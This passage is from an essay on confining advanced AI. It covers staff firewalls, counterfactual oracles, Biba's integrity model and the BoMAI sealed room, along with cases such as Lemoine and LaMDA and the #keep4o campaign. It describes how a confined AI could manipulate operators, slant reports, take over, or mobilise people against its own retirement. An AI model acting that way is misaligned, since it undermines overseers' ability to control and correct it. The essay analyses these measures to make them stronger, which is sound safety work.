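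This argument is strong when the restriction applies to only one developer and lasts indefinitely. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the disadvantage. Shorter restrictions are also easier to accept. If heavy containment makes work ten times slower, a company might tolerate two weeks of testing taking 20 weeks before a major release, but no company would accept a two-year project taking 20 years.

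An organisation can also use different grades for different purposes. It might allow only short answers until a new AI has passed its first tests, then permit longer text for AI-facing staff while still limiting what the board sees. But the early tests reveal little because the answers are so short, so the organisation will have little evidence when it decides whether to permit longer text.

### An oracle rewarded for answers that nobody reads

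Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "counterfactual oracle", a design that would let the AI give long answers. It tries to remove the AI's reason to influence its readers by rewarding it only when nobody reads its answer. An online announcement titled *Oracle paper* compares the general problem to one in cryptography, where Alice wants answers from her oracle without letting it pass key information to an eavesdropper called Eve.

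The procedure has five steps:

1. Staff ask the AI to predict something they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The AI writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw decides what happens next. With a small probability p, a program hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the organisation shuts the AI down with a reward of zero, and only then do the staff read the answer.
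5. If there is an erasure, an automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the AI for accuracy.

The reward follows a proper scoring rule, under which the AI gets the highest average reward by giving its honest expectation. A common example is −(F − o)², where F is the real outcome and o is the AI's answer. Suppose F is equally likely to be 0 or 10. If the AI answers 5, its honest expectation, it scores −25 whatever happens. If it answers 10, it scores either 0 or −100, which averages to −50.

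The AI's expected reward for the whole procedure is:

p × (expected score if nobody reads the answer) + (1 − p) × 0

Any effect the answer has on a reader belongs to the second term, which is always zero, so an answer that persuaded the staff to release the AI would earn it no extra reward. The probability p changes the size of the total but not which answer is best. An AI that wants only this reward will therefore give the most accurate answer for a world in which nobody reads it.

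That world can differ from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody read a prediction, the company made its normal profit. When people read it, the profit was 70 percent of the normal figure plus 60 percent of the prediction, so a company that would normally make 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the unread predictions but not for the ones people read.

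Such an oracle is unsuitable for questions whose answers change the outcome, such as which share price will rise. It could still be useful for warnings. If it predicts an accident in the case where nobody reads the prediction, the staff can read it and prevent the accident.

The design also requires somebody to find out the true answer after each erasure. An organisation that asks whether a medical treatment works must be willing to test it whenever the program hides the answer. A small p makes these checks rarer but slows learning, because the AI learns only from erasures. With p at 1 percent, the organisation would have to ask about 100,000 questions to give the AI 1,000 graded examples. If a question concerns events three months away, its grade also takes three months to arrive.

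If an oracle's answer disappears, the staff must do without it, even if the question is urgent, and must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate the second question and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Its prediction would then depend on how that answer influenced them, which the design is meant to prevent.

The most demanding assumptions concern the AI itself. It must have no way to act except through its answer, and it must be unable to tamper with the automated system that grades it. To cover the worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the AI as arbitrarily intelligent, but they assume that it wants to maximise its reward and gets none from being released after the shutdown.

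Developers may not be able to count on that. Training can give an AI a goal that its developers didn't intend, and if it wants to be free for a reason other than this reward, a reward of zero will not discourage it. It would then have a strong reason to manipulate whoever reads its answers. One of the main reasons developers confine an AI is to find out what its goals are, so they may not know whether it cares only about this reward.

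## Keeping AI-facing staff apart from everyone else

Limits on the channel don't restrict what people do with a message after reading it. Someone who has picked up an idea from the AI can repeat it over lunch, in their own words and at any length. The organisation therefore also needs rules about what AI-facing staff may tell colleagues and where they may work afterwards.

### Contact, transfer and leaving

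The proposed rules for model whisperers control contact with colleagues mainly by removing, within 24 hours, any whisperer who urges others to talk to the model. A "model relation manager" must be told of the attempt within eight hours. The 24-hour deadline is slow, because someone who keeps access for one more working day can spend another four hours with the model under the whisperers' own limits. It would be safer to suspend access at once and decide later whether the person had a good reason.

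A whisperer who cannot judge an answer about protein chemistry may have good reason to show it to a chemist. The rules make no exception for this, so a sensible organisation would add one. A supervisor could decide on such requests without reading the AI's answer and, after approving one, count the chemist as AI-facing.

The sanction covers invitations to talk to the model but not conversations about it, so a whisperer may still tell colleagues that the model is brilliant and its critics are unfair. A complete ban would be hard to enforce in a shared building and would prevent warnings as well as praise. The organisation can at least ensure that AI-facing staff manage nobody outside their group. Martin and Mercer list authority over other people and knowledge of the organisation's security arrangements among the advantages insiders have over outside attackers.

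The ban on moving whisperers to any other post guards against a slower way for the model to influence its safeguards. Without the ban, an engineer could spend a year with the model, come to agree with it about which safeguards are pointless, and then take a job deciding on safeguards, all without anyone breaking a rule.

A permanent ban on moving to other teams is hard on evaluators, who can then change jobs only by leaving the company. The company has no say over where they go, and they might have more influence at a rival laboratory or a regulator than they would have had by staying. Evidence that most of the effect of a short conversation fades within months also favours a waiting period over a permanent ban, although nobody knows how quickly the effect of a year of contact would fade.

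When whisperers leave, the company disables their access within 24 hours. The exit interview can help the company decide which of their old reports to check again. The rules also bar outside personnel from the job, because contractors change employers often and a ban on transfers would hardly restrict them. But this also means that nobody independent questions the model directly.

### Reports in a fixed format

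The organisation needs reports from AI-facing staff, but it can restrict the form those reports take. Staff might answer twelve multiple-choice questions with five options each, such as how many of the AI's factual claims turned out to be true. The completed form carries at most 12 × log₂ 5, or about 28 bits, compared with about 3,000 for a page of free text, so it has no room for the AI's arguments or the writer's enthusiasm.

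A form covers only the questions somebody thought of in advance, so it misses anything the AI does that nobody foresaw. Adding a box for "other remarks" lets the AI's arguments reach people outside the barrier again. One compromise is to send such remarks to a colleague inside the barrier, who can propose a new question for the form. People outside would then learn that something odd had happened without reading the AI's explanation of it. A compromised staff member could still tick "no concerns".

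### Biba's integrity model

Military computer scientists worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. They already had rules to stop secrets from reaching people without clearance. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, addresses the opposite danger, that untrustworthy data or programs would corrupt trusted ones. For example, many people need to read a database of transport routes, but very few should be able to change it, because a false entry could disrupt military logistics in an emergency.

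The model divides a system into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. Each subject s and object o has an integrity level, written here as L(s) or L(o), and a higher level means more trust. The strictest version has three rules:

- A subject may read an object only if L(s) ≤ L(o), so trusted subjects may not read less trusted data.
- A subject may change an object only if L(o) ≤ L(s), so less trusted subjects may not write to more trusted data.
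- A subject may call on another subject to do something only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

These rules also cover indirect transfers. Suppose information travels along a chain in which each subject reads one object and writes the next. Each subject's level is no higher than that of the object it read, and the next object's level is no higher than the subject's. The level therefore never rises along the chain, so nothing from a less trusted object can reach a more trusted one, however long the chain is. A staff firewall is meant to give the same guarantee to people who have never talked to the AI.

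MITRE illustrates direct and indirect attacks with a threat to someone's life. An attacker might use a knife, which is direct, or poison the victim's food, which is indirect. A safe policy therefore keeps possible attackers away from the victim and ensures that nobody hires them as cooks. Forbidding whisperers to edit the company's code is like taking away the knife, and the ban on transfers is like keeping them out of the kitchen.

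The guarantee depends on how well people assign the levels. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on the model, points out that a subject cannot leak a secret without reading it but can introduce bad information without reading any. Some trust in the subjects is therefore unavoidable. MITRE was fairly relaxed about this, reasoning that someone trusted to keep secrets is unlikely to commit sabotage. That may hold when the concern is spies, but a loyal and discreet employee can still repeat an AI's false claim in good faith.

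MITRE also considers looser versions, which differ in what happens when a trusted subject reads less trusted data. Each roughly corresponds to a way an organisation might treat its staff.

| Version | What happens to the reader | Counterpart in a staff firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system refuses the request | Engineers never see reports from AI-facing staff |
| Low-water mark | The reader's level falls to that of the data | Anyone who reads a transcript becomes AI-facing |
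| Ring | The reader keeps its level and must check the data itself | A manager reads the report and relies on their own judgement |
| Audit only | The system records the possible corruption but prevents nothing | The company keeps a log of who read what |

The low-water mark resembles the whisperer proposal, in which contact with the model permanently restricts what a person may do. MITRE calls the low-water mark's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and recover only by starting afresh. An engineer who opened a transcript by mistake would have the same problem but could not start afresh. MITRE recommends strict integrity instead, but concedes that some users may find it too cumbersome.

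### One design and three people

Suppose an AI proposes a cooling system that would cut a data centre's electricity use by 30 percent. The AI's output and the person who talks to the AI are at level 1. An engineer who could build the system is at level 2, and the manager who would approve it is at level 3.

Under strict integrity, the interlocutor may read the design and write a report on it, but the report stays at level 1. The engineer may not read the report, because her level is higher. The interlocutor may not put the design in the engineer's project files or ask her to build it, and the manager never hears of it. Because the rules depend on where the design came from and not on its quality, they prevent a possible sabotage but also the saving that was the reason for asking the AI.

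Information can still flow towards the AI. The engineer is allowed to write down what the data centre needs, and the interlocutor is allowed to read this and pass it on to the AI. An organisation that also wants to hide information from the AI would have to add the older secrecy rules, which stop people with secrets from writing to less secret places. If the AI were at the bottom of both scales, nothing could pass in either direction.

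Most organisations would probably adopt something like the ring version and let the engineer read and judge the report herself, which would leave her judgement as the only safeguard between the AI and the manager.

### What an independent check would have to do

To let the design through safely, the organisation needs an exception to the rules: a checker that takes in level 1 material and issues it at level 2. MITRE needed a similar exception for the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has to accept inputs from ordinary programs. It recommended copying each input into the kernel's own protected memory and checking it there, so that no outside program can change it after the check.

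A cooling system is harder to check than an input to a kernel. The engineer would have to write the requirements and tests before seeing the design, because otherwise the design could influence the tests. The checker should receive the drawings and the parts list but not the AI's reasons or the interlocutor's recommendation. The builders must then build exactly the version that passed.

The checker also has to look for things that nobody asked for. The system might use 30 percent less electricity, as promised, and still include a remote connection that somebody could use to overheat the servers. A test of electricity use would not reveal this. Checkers become AI-facing to some extent, although the AI has less scope to persuade them through a drawing than in a conversation.

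Suppose 5 percent of the AI's designs contain a deliberate flaw, and the check catches 90 percent of those but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones. About 0.55 percent of the approved designs would then be flawed, down from 5 percent. That might satisfy the engineer but not the manager, who is deciding whether to spend millions. Repeating the check would tend to miss the same flaws, so the manager needs a different kind of check. The 90 percent catch rate also depends on the AI being unable to find out what the checker looks for.

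If checking a design takes nearly as much work as inventing it, the AI has saved the company very little. *Data Integrity Capacity of Secure Systems* cites a report by the US National Research Council that called building trustworthy systems from untrustworthy components a "holy grail". A company that passes an AI's ideas through its staff is attempting something similar.

### An operator in a sealed room

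The strictest design locks the person in with the AI. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a system, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, an AI that learns to choose whatever actions earn it the most reward. A very capable reinforcement learner might do best by taking control of its own reward and disabling anyone who could interfere. The design is meant to remove that incentive.

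BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the door opens only after the computer has ended the episode and recorded a reward of zero for every remaining step. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

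The incentive argument follows from this arrangement. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

where the r's are the rewards for the m steps of the current episode. It gives no weight to later episodes, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it myopic. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then all m rewards are fixed. Power over the outside world would therefore add nothing to the sum. Even if BoMAI knew exactly how to seize such power, it would have no reason to try.

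The argument requires that no information leaves the room during an episode, so an appendix describes a room that a nation or a large company could afford. The operator works in a glass box inside two concrete boxes. A near-vacuum separates the layers, and a metal cage blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, because the computer is inside a wall, out of reach. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than coal mining.

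This design includes a human operator because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need a human judge, not as a safety measure. The design is meant to prevent a takeover even if the operator fails to resist the AI, whereas a staff firewall relies on its people to resist.

### The theorem and its assumption

Even if outside power is useless to BoMAI, BoMAI has to learn that, and its experience may not be enough to teach it. Suppose it considers two explanations of where its reward comes from. One is that the reward is whatever the operator types, and the other is that it is whatever number the computer's memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit everything BoMAI has observed. But under the second, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

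Cohen and colleagues therefore design BoMAI to favour explanations in which the outside world doesn't change during an episode. BoMAI compares many world-models, programs that predict its observations and rewards, and plans with the most probable one. Each model can use only ℓ cells of memory for its calculations during an episode, but has unlimited memory between episodes. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one-half, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight it would otherwise have. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need extra cells, so it should start with less weight.

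A world-model is benign, roughly, if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused in the same episode. The main safety theorem is:

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1

A severe enough penalty on memory can thus bring the probability as close to 1 as the developers like. The proof has three steps. The models BoMAI chooses eventually become very accurate. With a severe enough penalty, BoMAI also eventually stops choosing models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. If every very accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than that, BoMAI eventually stops choosing such models.

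That last "if" is the Space Requirements Assumption, which Cohen and colleagues do not prove. They offer some preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks, but say they do not claim to have settled the question. They compared the size of each task with the width of the smallest neural network that did better than average. The networks for tasks with two to four variables had between 8 and 24 units in their widest layer. The two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600 units, a fourfold difference that size cannot explain. Choosing actions in a small simulation also differs from modelling a room and the world around it.

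The proof also assumes that the models BoMAI considers include a true model of the world, which requires a collection of models so large that nobody could run the program. A separate result, on usefulness, shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, but less and less often as BoMAI learns. A severe memory penalty probably slows this learning, because it reduces the starting weight of the true model along with the others.

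### Objections to the sealed room

The theorem shows that BoMAI eventually becomes safe, but it doesn't establish when. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it understood the outside world well enough to plan anything there. This is plausible, particularly if the mentor demonstrates it, but it is not part of the proof.

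Cohen invited criticism of an earlier version in an online discussion, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, and offered cash prizes for the best comments. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected there that the theorem proves less than the intuition behind it. A result about the long run assumes that nothing irreversible goes wrong first. Cohen and colleagues later replaced two of the original assumptions with the one about memory, but the revised theorem still concerns only the long run.

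Another objection, more relevant to a staff firewall, is that BoMAI earns reward by satisfying the operator and so has an incentive to manipulate the operator's judgement. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI earns more reward by answering no, because the episode ends if the operator leaves for hospital. Cohen accepted that the system would aim for answers that sound plausible to the operator. Christiano added that people relying on such answers would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

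Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of deception isn't dangerous in the way a takeover is, so developers can keep adjusting the system until it works. If an answer turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can go in, hear a new proposal, and ask in the next episode for the best argument against it. This reply works if someone finds the mistake before it does serious harm. It also relies on an AI that is rewarded for convincing the team, and that AI would earn as much for a convincing but false criticism of a sound proposal as for a true criticism.

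In the online discussion, Cohen also described an early idea for rewarding answers that are true as well as plausible. After hearing an answer, the operator would make a prediction about a randomly chosen question, and the AI's reward would depend on the prediction's accuracy. He was not confident in the idea, and noted that such a system might respond to a question about cures for cancer by saying that the operator had larger gaps in their knowledge of economics.

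### After the door opens

The room stops isolating the operator once they leave with an answer from the AI. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI can affect the outside world by making the operator its agent, "knowingly or unknowingly". It might even threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that such a threat would be hard to make credible, since the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving. That is a fair answer to a threat, which the operator knows about, but an operator who has unknowingly accepted a bad design has no reason to do nothing. Operators could avoid this risk by never acting on the AI's answers, but then there would be no point in asking for them.

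In Biba's terms, the operator leaves with level 1 information, which the engineer still may not read without a check. If BoMAI really optimizes only for the current episode, this check should be easier than usual. A flaw in the design would be there because it helped impress the operator. BoMAI would gain nothing by hiding it from an engineer who tests the design next week, so ordinary tests would have a good chance of finding it.

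If the AI has some other goal, which developers cannot currently rule out, the sealed room increases the risk because the operator spends the whole episode alone with a persuasive system and cannot ask a colleague for a second opinion. BoMAI also learns from earlier episodes, so it could learn what persuades a particular operator and use it the next time. A company that built such a room would still need to withhold release authority from the operator and have someone else check the answers.

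## How AI-facing staff carry the AI's influence outward

Everything an organisation learns from a confined AI reaches it through a person, whether that person works at an ordinary desk or walks out of a sealed room. The central objection to staff firewalls starts from this fact:

1. The organisation wants to learn from the AI, so AI-facing staff must be free to tell somebody what they have found.
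2. It screens and trains these people so that others can rely on what they report.
3. Over weeks or months, the AI brings one of them round to a conclusion that serves its ends.
4. This person repeats the conclusion to colleagues, sincerely and in their own words.
5. The colleagues treat it as the judgement of a trusted expert. Nobody has trained them to resist the AI, and they believe that the firewall is keeping its influence away from them.

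The staff member now carries the AI's influence to colleagues. Careful screening may make this worse, because it selects reliable people, whose advice colleagues are more likely to follow.

The objection is partly right, because limits on permissions and message length can't stop someone from holding an opinion. But people pass on less than they receive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaders lost their lead over debating champions when they wrote at human speed and length, and a staff member who explains the AI's case over lunch faces the same limits. The AI also can't adjust its arguments to a colleague it never hears from, unless the staff member reports the colleague's doubts to it, which an organisation could forbid.

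The staff member's colleagues trust them, an advantage the persuaders in those experiments didn't have. Nobody has measured whether this extra trust outweighs the lost detail.

### Opinions, reports and finished work

A compromised staff member may argue for what they now believe, for instance that a restriction is pointless or that the AI deserves more freedom. This is the easiest kind of influence to notice. Colleagues know they are hearing an opinion and can ask for reasons or disagree.

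A slanted report is hard to notice because every sentence in it can be true. Suppose a staff member makes 20 observations of the AI, 14 reassuring and six worrying. The report has room for ten, and the staff member picks nine reassuring ones and one worrying one because the other worrying ones now seem to have innocent explanations. Readers see an AI that behaved well 90 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, and the staff member may feel that the report is fair.

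The AI's influence can also spread through finished work, such as code, a test procedure or a statistical method. Colleagues adopt the work because it works well, and they may never learn that it came from the AI. The staff member who passes it on need not be compromised. They may distrust the AI and still fail to notice that the test procedure it suggested misses one kind of misbehaviour. Colleagues may still be using the procedure years after that staff member has left.

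Rules about what AI-facing staff may say to colleagues mostly address advocacy. Catching a slanted report requires comparing it with the full record, and finished work needs a check by someone who doesn't rely on the author's opinion of it. An organisation that worries only about employees the AI has won over will therefore overlook slanted reports and finished work, the routes that attract the least attention.

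### Does influence spread from one person to the next?

Isolating a few people makes sense only if influence weakens as it passes from person to person. Even if being persuaded by the AI doesn't make someone more persuasive, as the whisperer proposal assumes, their ordinary ability to persuade others may be enough to spread the AI's influence.

Suppose a compromised staff member talks to ten colleagues and has a 5 percent chance of convincing each of them, independently of the others. The chance of convincing at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. On average, the staff member convinces half a person. If everyone who is convinced goes on to do the same, the expected number of people affected, including the original staff member, is:

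1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

The influence dies out quickly, but it still has a 40 percent chance of getting past the firewall, and reaching one person is enough if that person holds release authority. Reducing the staff member's contacts from ten to two would cut the chance to about 10 percent. The 5 percent figure is only an example, but the calculation shows that a firewall can fail even when ideas don't spread like an epidemic.

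The persuasion experiments measure only the views of the person who talked to the AI, so they don't show how much that person then influences others. Researchers could measure this inexpensively by having an AI change some people's views on a policy, asking those people to discuss it with others who had never talked to the AI, and recording how far the second group's views moved. So far, the evidence consists of a few public cases, none of which involved a confined AI or a staff firewall.

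### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI team, had the job of testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, was prejudiced. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul* (2022), he asked it about religion and other topics, then continued out of personal interest. Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, said LaMDA told him one day that it had a soul. CNN (2022) reported that after thousands of messages with LaMDA, he claimed it had reached a level of consciousness.

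He first raised the matter inside the company, sharing a cautiously worded document with Google's top executives in April. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* quotes its statement that nobody could yet answer definitively whether LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel.

Lemoine also published *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), an interview that he and a collaborator at Google had conducted with LaMDA. By his account, they joined several sessions together and edited some of their own prompts but none of LaMDA's replies. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu quote a prompt in which he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed enthusiastically. Because the prompt suggested the answer, the exchange may show Lemoine influencing LaMDA at least as much as the reverse.

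The executives were not convinced, and Lemoine says one vice president laughed at him. Google said he then tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about the company's allegedly unethical activities (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous*). SFist's *Google engineer claims AI chatbot has a soul gets put on leave* (2022) cites a New York Times report that he also gave documents to a US senator's office. The documents concerned a different complaint, that Google and its technology discriminated on the basis of religion.

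Lemoine disputes the story about the lawyer. He said that LaMDA had asked him to find one, so he invited a lawyer to his house, where the lawyer talked to LaMDA and LaMDA "chose to retain his services". Lemoine calls himself "just the catalyst" in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022). The lawyer later backed off, and Lemoine said this was because the lawyer feared disbarment.

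Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June and dismissed him in July for breaking its employment and data security rules. (CNN says he announced the leave on 6 June, but other reports say it began after he published the interview on 11 June.) Google told Engadget that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that his claims were "wholly unfounded" (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*). It also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and no one else had made such a claim. Outside experts almost unanimously agreed with Google. David Pfau, a scientist at Google's sister company DeepMind, likened the belief that language models are intelligent to the old belief that cameras steal people's souls.

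The case is fairly reassuring about whether influence spreads. Lemoine had strong convictions and access to top executives, but his belief doesn't seem to have taken hold among his colleagues. He did attract attention, and his interview reached a huge audience. Only the lawyer seems to have taken LaMDA's side, and by Lemoine's account he had talked to LaMDA himself. Lemoine had introduced him to the AI, which is grounds for removal under the proposed rules for model whisperers.

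The reported numbers also suggest that people like Lemoine were rare. If "hundreds" means about 300, a random group of five would have had less than a 2 percent chance of including him. But Google's statement covers only people who spoke up, so others may have felt as he did and kept quiet. A more capable AI might also convince more people.

There is no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to recruit anybody. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI team, argued that such systems develop no intent and only model how people express it. But staff can carry an AI's influence outward even if the AI doesn't intend it. Lemoine would have made the same efforts on LaMDA's behalf whether the replies that moved him came from a plan or from patterns in human dialogue.

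### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Far more people have campaigned for GPT-4o, which OpenAI made the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. Many protested on X under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive restored GPT-4o as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described dependence on it for work. More than half expressed none of the ten themes Lai looked for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate grief for a public audience, so the percentages are weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general.

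Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change. Lai found that posts about losing the freedom to choose a model were associated with demands for users' rights. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and also found that users objected both to losing the model and to how the company managed the change. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, which is an odd choice here because it is a smaller model from the same family as the one in dispute.

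OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking promises and giving too little notice (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). Over 21,000 people signed a petition, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model That Some Users Literally Fell in Love With* (Small, 2026). Some users built their own versions of the model before it disappeared (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI went ahead anyway, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

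*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) takes the darker view of these events, citing a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem. The paper suggests that the campaign expressed grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Grief clearly played a part, but it doesn't explain the complaint of someone who had built a business around the model and lost access to it without notice.

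Most of the protesters in these campaigns seem to have used GPT-4o themselves, and social media helped them find each other. So the campaigns also don't show influence passing from the model's users to people who had never used it.

The reversal in August is more relevant to a staff firewall. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had said they needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The unhappiness of valued customers was reason enough, even if nobody at the company believed that the model deserved to survive. A laboratory might similarly relax a restriction to keep a brilliant evaluator who threatens to resign. Staff can therefore carry an AI's influence into a decision without persuading the people who make it to share their opinion of the AI.

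### Users who post what their chatbots write

In 2025 some people went further and promoted their chatbots in public. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts and described a recurring pattern. A user would come to believe that their chatbot had awakened as a conscious being with its own persona. The user then posted less and less about their old interests and more and more manifestos, poems and appeals for AI rights that the chatbot had written. Some users ended up posting almost nothing else.

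Many also published short texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a sharp rise in April and a decline from August. Most began with GPT-4o.

Lopez compares the personas to parasites when the relationship harms the user, and stresses that parasites in nature don't need intentions. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, asks what the comparison predicts. The question is fair because a vivid comparison can make a loose collection of cases look like a single phenomenon.

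The posts certainly exist, but the number of people involved is much less certain. Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez also had few full conversations to read. In those few, the user had often begun with one of the published texts, which suggests that some people went looking for the experience. One commenter objected that Lopez had not supported the claim that most cases were harmful. Others thought that the users took the initiative and the chatbots reflected the users' own ideas back to them.

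Lopez also reports that people in ordinary Reddit communities quickly shut these posts down. Readers who took up the idea could paste the published text into a chatbot and have the experience themselves. As with Lemoine's lawyer, one person made the introduction, and much of the further influence came from the second person's own contact with an AI.

This suggests that it matters more for a staff firewall to stop invitations and copied output than to stop every casual remark. But the evidence comes from conspicuous cases, such as manifestos and petitions. Influence that spreads quietly between colleagues, for example through a slightly slanted report, could be common and still be missing from it.

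### Advisers who rely on the AI

Directors and ministers rarely have time to study technical questions, so they ask advisers, who may rely on an AI. This could be dangerous even if the AI isn't a brilliant persuader. If its advice is usually good, people who follow it will do better than people who don't, which gives everyone a reason to keep trusting it.

False advice from the AI may look well supported if several staff repeat it. Suppose three AI-facing staff each brief a different director, and the directors compare notes before deciding whether to lift a restriction. The directors initially think the restriction is as likely to be necessary as unnecessary, and they believe each staff member is right 80 percent of the time. If three independent advisers say it is unnecessary, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or 64 to 1, which is about 98 percent. But if all three are repeating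 the view of one AI that is itself right 80 percent of the time, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Directors who treat the three briefings as independent will therefore be far more confident than they should be.

Sceptics reply that decision-makers have always had untrustworthy advisers. Technical experts often exaggerate threats in their own field, and some have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. On this view, an AI's influence through advisers would be an old problem, and catastrophe would require something much stronger.

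This reply works when the decision-maker knows which way an adviser leans. A minister can expect a general to overstate military threats and allow for it. But a board doesn't know what a confined AI is trying to achieve, so it can't tell which way to correct the advice of people who have spent months talking to the AI. The sceptics concede that the reply also works less well when a question is so difficult that the board has to accept the experts' conclusion. Whether an advanced AI is safe may well be such a question.

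Some sceptics would call the danger excessive reliance on a competent adviser rather than persuasion. This distinction affects the remedy, because teaching directors to recognise manipulation won't help them if the advice contains none, but consulting an adviser who has had no contact with the AI might.

### What the records miss

Suppose the AI suggests a change to a server's settings. Two days later, a staff member mentions the idea to an engineer, who makes the change through the proper procedure about ten weeks after that. The log records the engineer's name, the time and the manager's approval. If the change opened a security hole, investigators will take it for an ordinary human mistake.

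*Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, by the security executive Zeltser, describes this gap in everyday office work. Zeltser writes that a fraudulent email or phone call leaves a trace investigators can look for, but that when an employee follows an AI's recommendation, the log usually records a legitimate action by the employee, with nothing connecting it to the conversation that prompted it. OWASP, which publishes security guidance, likewise warns of AI systems that manipulate people into performing the final, recorded action.

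A staff firewall has an advantage here because all the AI's messages pass through a few channels, and the organisation can keep every message. But those records don't link a message to something a person did ten weeks later. To record that link, the organisation could ask staff to mark every proposal, document and piece of code that draws on the AI's output, and require colleagues to keep the mark when they reuse the material. Investigators could then trace the server's settings back to the session of 1 March.

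The marks will never be complete, since people forget where they got an idea, particularly after explaining it in their own words a few times. The staff member might sincerely remember coming up with the new settings themselves. Searching the transcripts for similar suggestions would find some of these cases, but it would also produce false matches, because an engineer can independently think of something the AI once mentioned. An organisation that trusted such matches too much would start attributing its employees' own ideas to the AI.

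Zeltser also recommends that a human confirm any high-impact action an AI suggests. This helps only if somebody knows that the suggestion came from an AI, so it depends on the same marks. A firewall would be safer if it required confirmation for every high-impact action, whoever suggested it.

### Compromised or right?

A staff member who speaks up for the AI may be right, and so may one whose opinion of it has improved between psychological checks. If the organisation treats every favourable finding as a sign that the staff member has been compromised, it cannot learn anything good about the AI, even when it is true.

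The more often uncompromised staff argue for loosening a restriction, the less suspicious it is when someone does. Suppose 5 percent of AI-facing staff are compromised and 80 percent of those argue for loosening it. The table shows the chance that a staff member who does so is compromised.

| Uncompromised staff who argue for loosening | Chance that an advocate is compromised |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
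| 20% | 17% |
| 2% | 68% |

In the middle row, advocacy raises the probability that a staff member is compromised from 5 to 17 percent, but five out of six advocates are still honest. The share in the left-hand column depends largely on whether the AI really deserves more freedom, which the organisation is trying to find out. It also depends on how the organisation treats people who speak up. If it punishes them, honest staff will keep quiet and advocacy will look like a reliable sign of compromise, as in the last row. Compromised staff would presumably learn to keep quiet too, and influence others through their reports instead.

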